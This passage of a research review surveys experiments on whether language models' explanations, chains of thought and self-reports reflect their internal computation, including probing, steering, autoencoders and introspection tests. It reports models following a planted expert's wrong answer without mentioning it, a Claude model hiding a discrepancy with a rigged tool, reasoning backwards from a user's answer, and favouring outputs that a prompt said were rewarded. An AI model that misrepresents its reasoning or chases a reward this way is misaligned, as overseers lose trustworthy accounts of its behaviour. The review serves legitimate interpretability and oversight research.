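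Neither score penalizes omissions, because NeuroFaith tests only whether the stated reasons are real. If Gemma's loan decisions depended on both credit score and grammar, an explanation that cited only the credit score would get full marks. The experiments with planted cues do test whether an explanation leaves out a real reason.

### Detecting and steering unfaithful explanations

Running NeuroFaith on every explanation would be slow, so Bhan and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict its results. The probes' F1 scores ranged from 61.1 to 74.5 per cent. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Random guessing on evenly divided cases would score about 50. The probes could help select explanations to inspect more closely, but they make too many mistakes to replace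 NeuroFaith.

The researchers also steered the model by adding the direction that separates faithful from unfaithful explanations to its activations while it explained its answers to the two-step questions. This made 8.7 to 11.1 per cent of unfaithful explanations faithful, depending on the model. In the Chomsky example, the new explanation correctly named Noam Chomsky as the husband. Steering away from a direction associated with hallucination worked almost as well, making 8.5 to 10.0 per cent of unfaithful explanations faithful.

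Steering worked best when the answer was right and the activations contained the correct intermediate, but the explanation did not name it. It fixed 40 to 58 per cent of these explanations. It fixed at most 2 per cent of the "explainer parrot" cases, where the explanation already named the right person, so rewording it could hardly help.

### Do a direct answer and a chain of thought share concepts?

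NeuroFaith applies to post hoc explanations. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues published a related test for chains of thought in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. They kept the questions where both answers matched and compared the model's activations just before each answer.

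To do this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its features resemble those of the transcoders used for Claude, but the autoencoder reconstructs an activation instead of imitating part of a layer. They treated each feature as a concept and measured how much the two runs' features overlapped. Then they removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. If it fell from 90 to 30 per cent, for example, the effect was 0.60.

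Removing the shared features had a clear effect, whereas removing an equal number of randomly chosen features active only in the direct run had almost none. For Qwen3-8B on logic questions, removing the shared features had 96 per cent of the effect of removing every active feature.

But the degree of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A high overlap score therefore cannot replace an intervention. The effect also varied between layers, by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so a score from a single layer could be misleading.

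A large effect is weaker evidence that the chain of thought is faithful than Wang and colleagues take it to be, because their score does not depend on whether the text is true. In both runs, the model has read the same question and is about to give the same answer, so its activations would probably have much in common even if the chain of thought gave false reasons. The researchers ruled out that the shared features represent only the answer, but these features could still represent the subject of the question. In a question about Chinese folk art, the researchers found that some features with a large effect had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

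### When the written steps decide the answer

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, September 2026) tests the text of chains of thought directly. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The altered step changed the result only in the last case.

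The Gemma 2 9B data consist of 21,238 continuations from 7,691 chains. Gemma followed the error more often on tasks that were harder for it, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. The figures below are percentages.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B: usual accuracy | Gemma 2 9B: followed the error | Llama 3.1 8B: followed the error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
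| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9 | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason from a model trained with reinforcement learning, followed errors less often, but it too followed them more often on tasks that were harder for it. Its usual accuracy was 52.4 per cent on the knowledge questions, 38.5 per cent on school maths and 20.2 per cent on hard reasoning.

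The comparison between tasks is not quite fair, because the errors in school maths were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other tasks were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried changed numbers on a hard arithmetic task. Gemma followed them 64.5 per cent of the time, 16 times as often as in school maths. In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and error type for 0.8 per cent.

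The type of error can matter more than those percentages suggest. On the hard arithmetic task, Gemma followed misleading statements only 18.6 per cent of the time, 46 percentage points less often than it followed changed numbers. The strongest evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from the knowledge questions, which all had the same format and the same types of error. The rate on those questions ranged from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for global facts.

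Some answers on the hard reasoning tasks had been wrongly scored as incorrect. Two people labelled a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24 per cent of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44 per cent under the original labels. They found 15 per cent for knowledge questions and none for school maths, so the trend remained but was weaker.

Jia and Mu also predicted from Gemma's activations whether it would follow an error, with 86.2 per cent accuracy. Predicting every time that it would ignore the error would have been about 72 per cent accurate. Steering along the direction they found changed none of 726 cases in which the model had ignored the error. Steering along eight directions combined, at the strongest setting, changed 14 of 57 cases in which it had followed the error. As with NeuroFaith, the behaviour was easier to detect than to control.

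Jia and Mu stress that they tested whether the text influences the answer, not whether the model's computation produced the text. In school maths, Gemma ignored 94.5 per cent of the errors, but its original reasoning may still have described its internal steps correctly. A chain of thought can also determine the answer and still misrepresent where its steps came from. For example, Claude worked backwards from the user's answer to get a cosine of 0.8, then presented that value as the result of a calculation.

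## Controls that internal evidence needs

The internal tests described so far judge explanations against what researchers find in a model's activations, but those findings can also mislead. For example, almost any edit to activations changes the output a little, whatever those activations represent. Eftekharizadeh studied what evidence would show that a post hoc explanation draws on whatever drove the answer. He planted the cause himself, as did the researchers who invented a Stanford professor's opinion, but he then looked for its influence inside the model.

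### An expert who favours the wrong option

Eftekharizadeh put the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. X was always a wrong option. Three models chose X about 22 per cent of the time without the sentence and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it.

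He then asked, "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and let the model write up to 48 tokens. The explanation attributed the answer to the expert in 0.4 per cent of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.8 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The short limit may have lowered these rates slightly. A manual check found eight mentions that his search patterns had missed, and seven of them were cut off by the limit just before naming the expert.

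The expert's opinion may have no effect on the computation that writes the explanation, or it may influence that computation without appearing in the text. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh compared prompts in which the expert favours X with prompts in which the expert favours another wrong option, Y. The model had to explain the answer X in both cases, even on the minority of questions where it had not followed the expert.

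Changing the expert's choice from X to Y slightly changes the probabilities for the explanation's first word. If the explanation draws on the model's internal representation of that choice, editing the representation should have a similar effect. Suppose rewriting the sentence raises the probability of one first word from 20 to 30 per cent, and editing the representation raises it from 20 to 21 per cent. The edit has a tenth of the effect, so the score is 0.1. The real score combines the probabilities of all possible first words.

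### Components that matter to any text

One common kind of internal evidence is a finding that a few components account for most of an effect. In an earlier experiment with a different cue, Eftekharizadeh found that 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer. That was 2.85 times as much as random sets recovered when their components were of the same kinds and from the same layers.

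The expert's effect on the explanation at first looked almost as concentrated, with a ratio of 2.42. But on a separate set of questions the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2.0 set in advance. The effect was also small compared with how much it varied between questions.

Some components help a model write fluent text of any kind. Disabling them will change an explanation whether or not they carry information about the expert, so finding a few influential components is weak evidence that the explanation uses that information. Comparing them with the random sets helps to rule this out, but a better comparison would use sets that also matter as much to text in general.

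### Activations copied from the answer run

Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that writes the explanation would give stronger evidence. When Eftekharizadeh did this with Qwen3-1.7B on 40 questions, the probabilities for the explanation's first word shifted by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of rewriting the expert's sentence. On its own, this result suggests that the explanation draws on what drove the answer.

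He then copied activations from a run in which the expert had favoured a different option. If the explanation used the expert's choice, this should have had a different effect, but the shift was 0.189. This happened because he had matched the activations by their position in the text, and the two texts did not line up, so activations from the expert's sentence had replaced those for words in the question.

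To fix this, he used a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". The difference between the two sources of activations was then −0.0017, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Their average effect was also indistinguishable from zero.

He also tried a sentence in which the expert recommended a nonexistent option. The average shift was about ten times as large as in the corrected test, but again it did not depend on which option the copied activations represented. A patching effect therefore shows that the explanation uses a variable only if the effect changes when the variable does.

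### Represented but not necessarily used

In his main test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a representation of the expert's choice and then edited it. He took activations at the last token before the answer and estimated how they changed with the option the expert had named. On questions he had not used for fitting, the estimates accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between the paired prompts, so the models represented the expert's choice almost perfectly.

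This is unsurprising, because the expert's sentence names the option and the best results came from the second or third layer, close to the input. Such decoding reveals little about how much a model uses the decoded information, as results from a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, show. The expert raised this model's choice of the named option by only 29.7 points, less than half the increase for Llama-3.2-3B, but the two models' activations represented the expert's choice about equally well. The same limit applies to NeuroFaith's test for two-step questions.

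To test whether the explanation depended on the representation, Eftekharizadeh edited the activations along the direction that separates X from Y, either erasing that component or replacing it with the value it would have had if the expert had favoured Y. The table gives the effects as percentages of the effect of rewriting the sentence. "None detected" means that the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero.

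| Model | Effect of erasing (per cent) | Effect of replacing (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none detected | none detected |
| Qwen3-8B | none detected | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | none detected |
| Llama-3.2-1B | none detected | 0.05 |

The effects are tiny. In Llama-3.2-3B, when rewriting the sentence would raise a word's probability by 10 points, erasing the component would raise it by about 0.03 points. Most edits left the wording of the explanation unchanged.

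The 0.28 per cent effect in Llama-3.2-3B was still reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction typical of the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh added a stricter null control, although many researchers would have concluded from the first comparison that the explanation used the expert's choice. A null control repeats a measurement with the variable of interest removed or scrambled. He shuffled the option labels separately for each question, fitted a new direction to them by the same method, and erased that direction instead.

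The scrambled direction, with edits of similar size, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance to count a result as specific to the expert's choice only if the control reproduced clearly less than half of the effect, so Llama-3.2-3B failed the test.

This control may be too strict, however. The scrambled direction comes from the same differences in activations, and most of the variation in those differences depends on which options the expert named. The direction could therefore still contain information about the expert's choice, mixed up across options. Erasing it might disrupt the model's use of that information, and the control would then reproduce part of a real effect. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test because shuffling also changes which options the method compares with one another.

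### One model passes

Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component instead of erasing it. The effect was small, at 0.05 per cent, but reliably above zero. The scrambled direction reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of it.

However, the edits along the scrambled direction were 36 to 39 per cent as large as those along the real one, and the edits along the random direction were only about 8 per cent as large. This imbalance is hard to avoid because the real direction points from X to Y, so switching from X to Y changes the activations more along that direction than along most others.

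If the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit of equal size would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65 per cent of it, close to or above the limit. This rough estimate shows how much the pass depends on the edits being different sizes. Eftekharizadeh did not rescale the edits afterwards, because adjusting an analysis once its results are known can produce whatever result one wants.

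Another problem affects all four models. An expert who favours X agrees with the answer the model has to explain, and one who favours Y disagrees with it. The explanation may therefore depend on whether the expert disagrees, regardless of which option the expert names.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that his tests did not establish that the explanations had causal access to the expert's opinion, but they did not rule it out either. He edited a single direction at one token, and the expert's sentence stayed in the prompt, where the model could still read it while writing the explanation. The relevant information might also be spread over several tokens, or take a form that his method cannot detect.

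The study has one author, and its four models have only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models that most people use. An expert's opinion stated in the prompt is also easier to locate than a bias a model acquired in training. But Eftekharizadeh fixed his criteria before analysing the final questions. This mattered because erasing the component in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.18 per cent that seemed reliable in a preliminary test but disappeared in the final one.

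### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. A brain scan contains so many measurements that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

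The paper argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing. The researchers then replaced all the numbers BERT had learned with random ones, trained new classifiers, and repeated this 100 times. The results for the trained model did not differ significantly from those for the random models at any layer.

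Random networks can do this well because the input already contains the information. A random network turns the word "awful" into a consistent list of numbers, which a classifier can learn to associate with bad reviews. The classifier's success is therefore poor evidence that the model worked out the sentiment itself, though the result does not show that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment.

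The paper proposes a test based on this comparison. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Suppose a classifier is 80 per cent accurate on a trained model's activations, and at least as accurate on the activations of seven out of 100 random networks. Then p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

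Some findings pass these controls. In Pythia-160M, a small model, a classifier could partly predict the locations of places from their names alone, before any layer had processed them. In the final layers, its predictions were more accurate with the trained model than with versions whose layers were random, so training had added geographical information.

This test shows whether training produced a pattern, but not whether the model uses it. A model may well use information that it only copies from the input, such as an expert's opinion. Eftekharizadeh tests for use more directly by editing the information and observing the explanation.

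Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, applied both kinds of check to models that reason in activations instead of words. Earlier researchers had found that one of these models, Coconut, seemed to consider several paths through a network of facts before settling on the right one, and they took this as evidence of how it reasoned. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that could not feed its activations back into itself and used fixed, learned placeholder tokens instead.

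They also removed Coconut's unwritten steps altogether. Accuracy barely changed on the path-finding task, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, but fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic. The steps therefore mattered a great deal for arithmetic and hardly at all for path-finding, which a readable pattern alone would not have shown.

### When several internal accounts fit

Interventions can also support more than one internal account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a toy network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. If researchers disable only one copy, the other keeps the output correct. They could report A alone or B alone as the mechanism, and either account would reproduce every output.

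The two accounts are equally simple, so researchers can't choose between them on simplicity. But when the input is 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output to 1, which rules out the account in which only B matters. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the account in which only A matters, so the network must use both.

If a loan decision had two such routes, one for a low credit score and one for poor grammar, a researcher who disabled only the credit-score route might wrongly conclude that an explanation citing the credit score was false. The interventions that would distinguish between the accounts are obvious in the toy network, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which ones would.

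### Putting activations into words

Eftekharizadeh had to decide in advance what to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English without anyone choosing a variable first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models.

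An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone. The researchers first train both on summaries of the text that produced each activation. Then they reward the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and penalize it for straying too far from its initial style.

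They measure success as the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture:

share captured = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

For example, if the average squared errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because features for a number ending in 91, already active before the tool call, outweighed one for a number ending in 92.

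The researchers also used descriptions to edit activations. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

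This edit could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers tried one that did not contain the intended answer. They asked Claude for an odd number, but the prompt also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. After they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and edited the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often.

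Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the edit shows only that the activation affected the choice. They say the activation might represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs instead of a belief, and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

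### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld also object to the training goal. An accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without revealing what it is about.

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph suggested that Claude first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The swap would probably not have had this effect unless Claude was using Texas as an intermediate step. An NLA's reconstruction score involves no such test of the model's behaviour.

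*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers that supports the objection. They started training one NLA in the usual way and another from descriptions full of implausible claims. The two reached similar reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7 per cent of the second's.

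Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found that NLAs invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, although the reconstructions improved. The researchers advise readers to look for general themes and for claims that recur at several tokens, and to confirm important findings by other methods. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious and states that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

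Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for other developers' open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text that had produced the activation. The text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

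These figures probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activations. If an activation contains a plan to end the next line with "rabbit", a description of that plan is correct even though the text so far does not support it. The invented names are harder to explain this way.

Many of the same descriptions were useful. Another language model, given only the description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, the descriptions became more informative, but unsupported claims also increased as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no such increase for Claude.

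Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined why training does not eliminate false details. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from one of the released NLAs with a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. Most specific claims could therefore be false without reducing the verbalizer's reward.

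The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive: in a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But the reconstructions survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that they depend more on the general subject than on particular facts.

False claims can even help the reconstruction. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose facts he knew. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information. For example, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a scene contains a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn that "mirror" stands for a lamp. Most of these codes stopped working when Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's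 descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of private codes in their NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. So although private codes are a demonstrated risk of this kind of training, they are probably not the main reason the released NLAs invent details.

### Attempts to reduce invention

Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor an activation with random noise added and has it use the description to remove the noise. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single best guess, so it gains nothing from a description that rules out some possible activations without changing the average of the possibilities. The noise-removal task can reward a description for including such information.

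In tests on three models, Flow-NLA's descriptions remained about as useful, and invention increased less during training. Invention persisted because the method still rewards descriptions for predicting activations and does not check them against the text. Adding such a check might teach the verbalizer to describe the text instead of the activation.

Dingeto changed the model under study instead. His method, RECAP, trains a model to keep chosen facts in its activations in a form that a simple classifier can read. On the artificial texts, new verbalizers stated these facts correctly almost every time and developed no private codes. In Pythia-160M, a new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with close to zero without RECAP.

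The classifier itself was more reliable. It usually gave the verbalizer's true claims higher scores than its false ones, even after Dingeto altered descriptions so that the reconstruction score would not reveal false claims. But developers would have to choose the facts in advance and train the model accordingly, which removes much of an NLA's appeal. RECAP also makes information readable but does not show that the model uses it.

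Researchers can also check an NLA by using it on a model with a known secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been trained to conceal a particular word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the altered models, the description revealed the secret word. Because the researchers already knew the word, they could judge the description without relying on the reconstruction score.

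## Models tested and trained to report on themselves

Blasi Núñez and colleagues could check an NLA's description because they already knew the word the model was hiding. Researchers can check a model's own reports in the same way, by planting a preference or an activation in the model and then asking it to report what was planted. They can also ask the model to predict its own behaviour and compare the prediction with what it does.

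### Preferences with known weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth was always shopping for a flat, for example, and Thor for a refrigerator. The two options in each choice differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

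score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a is the option's value on an attribute, adjusted to a common scale, and w is the weight. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −80 and his other weights are close to zero, he will nearly always take the flat with the lower ceiling.

The researchers gave the models 50 choices per character but never the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights each model was using, which correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The answers correlated with these estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

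The models could not have inferred their preferences from their earlier choices, because those were not in the conversation. Common sense would not have helped much either, because a random weight is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

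Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters improved their reports of the weights for the other half, which reached correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. The models also got better at describing preferences that nobody had trained into them, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This second result matters most for ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because those preferences probably follow common sense, and another model might guess them equally well.

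Plunkett and colleagues did not test how the models arrived at their reports. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also train it to say that it likes them, without the statement drawing on whatever drives the choice. In any case, the attribute weights describe only how the choices depend on the inputs. A model can choose as if it were adding up five weighted attributes without computing that sum.

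### Predicting its own answers

If a model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples of that behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about hypothetical answers. For instance, a model might continue the words "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model for the second character of the answer it would give to those words, so the correct reply was "u". The model had to reply without writing any reasoning.

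In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B was trained on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o was trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

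The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the training questions were about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Predictions based on memorized facts about itself would have matched the old behaviour better.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, silently working out their answer and then the property they are asked about. That would explain why they failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. But simulating itself doesn't show a model why it gives an answer. Claude could work out that it would answer 95 to 36 + 59, and report that its answer would be odd, without access to the two paths that produce the 95.

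The self-advantage also disappeared on a question that matters a great deal for explanations: whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time about whether its own answer would change, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Even where the advantage exists, it may not come from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Binder and colleagues tested both directions, which rules out one model simply being better at the task, but each model may still find its own habits easier to learn. The advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found for models' own explanations may have the same cause. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026)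 reports privileged access in frontier models on a benchmark built to exclude inference from outside, though the ability did not transfer easily between models or tasks.

### Noticing a planted activation

Lindsey tested reports about internal states more directly, by putting a known state into the model. To represent "dust", he took Claude's activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for similar requests about other words. He then told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

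A trial counted as a success only if Claude answered coherently, reported detecting an injected concept before writing the word for it, and then named the concept. Without the rule about order, Claude could have inferred the concept from its own text, for example from repeated mentions of dust. At the best injection strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the commercial Claude models reported a detection in 100 trials.

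To test whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The share of yes answers did not rise. Another version of the prompt tested whether Claude claimed a detection only because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as dust. This version allowed Claude to name any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

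In one failure, with the concept "ocean" injected, Claude's output denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that even when Claude names the concept correctly, the rest of its description, such as how the thought felt, may be made up.

In another of his experiments, Claude's report was closer to an explanation of an answer. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. When he also added a pattern representing bread to the activations that came before the word, Claude said the word was intended. The text was identical both times, so Claude's account of its own output depended on its earlier activations. Eftekharizadeh looked for this kind of causal access in explanations of multiple-choice answers and could not establish it. In the bread experiment,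 however, the added pattern may only have made the word seem to fit the conversation, in which case Claude judged the fit and did not recall an intention.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, again found moderate detection rates and no false positives. They conclude that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also cite a study in which light additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent and correct naming to 71.2 per cent, on concepts not included in that training. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters learned to report injected concepts it had not met in training.

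### What the models notice

In Lindsey's main experiment, Claude's activations were unusual only when he had tampered with them. Claude could therefore succeed by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had changed its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated these two abilities by adding trials without any injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

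Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey had found, with few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But they also reported injected thoughts when the prompt alone had pushed them towards a concept. The researchers then gave the models a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still favoured the injected-thought answer and did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

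They could not repeat the test on Claude, because outsiders cannot access its activations. Lindsey has some evidence that Claude does better. When he injected a word while Claude was reading an unrelated sentence, it could often name the word as its "thought" and still copy the sentence correctly.

A planted activation may also be unusually easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Random guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

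| Stage of OLMo's training | Classifier correct (per cent) | Model correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

When OLMo's weights were still random, the classifier was already right 37.2 per cent of the time, so a disturbance leaves a trace that spreads through the network even without training. OLMo may later have learned to use that trace, but the experiment does not show that its answers relied on what the classifier read. The released model's accuracy also depends on where the disturbance enters. It fell from 89.6 per cent to 37.7 per cent when the researchers moved the disturbance from the first layer to the seventh. There is no evidence that the reason for a loan decision leaves such a clear trace, so Rubin and colleagues caution against inferring from such successes that a model can report on its computation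 in general.

### Training a model to explain its own parts

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach models to report on their internals, using the results of standard interpretability methods as the correct answers. In their main experiment, the model had to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers replaced a word in the prompt with a feature's direction and asked the model what it represented; a correct answer might be "city names". A language model scored each description from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a published label.

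Several models were trained to describe the same features. The table also shows how similar each model's activations are to Llama-3.1-8B's on the same text.

| Who describes Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score | Similarity of activations (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a trained adapter | 74.1 | 21.5 |
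| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own features. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen fits that conclusion, and it widens to 49.7 against 21.1 on a related test with whole activations. But privileged access should give a model an advantage over every outside observer, and two close relatives did just as well as the model itself. The relatives seem to do well because they represent things in nearly the same way, which makes the inserted direction easy for them to interpret. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues find that similar activations predict better descriptions.

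The version of Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 on the base model's features, higher than the base model itself (43.5) and Llama-3.1-8B (34.5). Skill at answering questions evidently mattered more here than whether a model was reporting on its own features.

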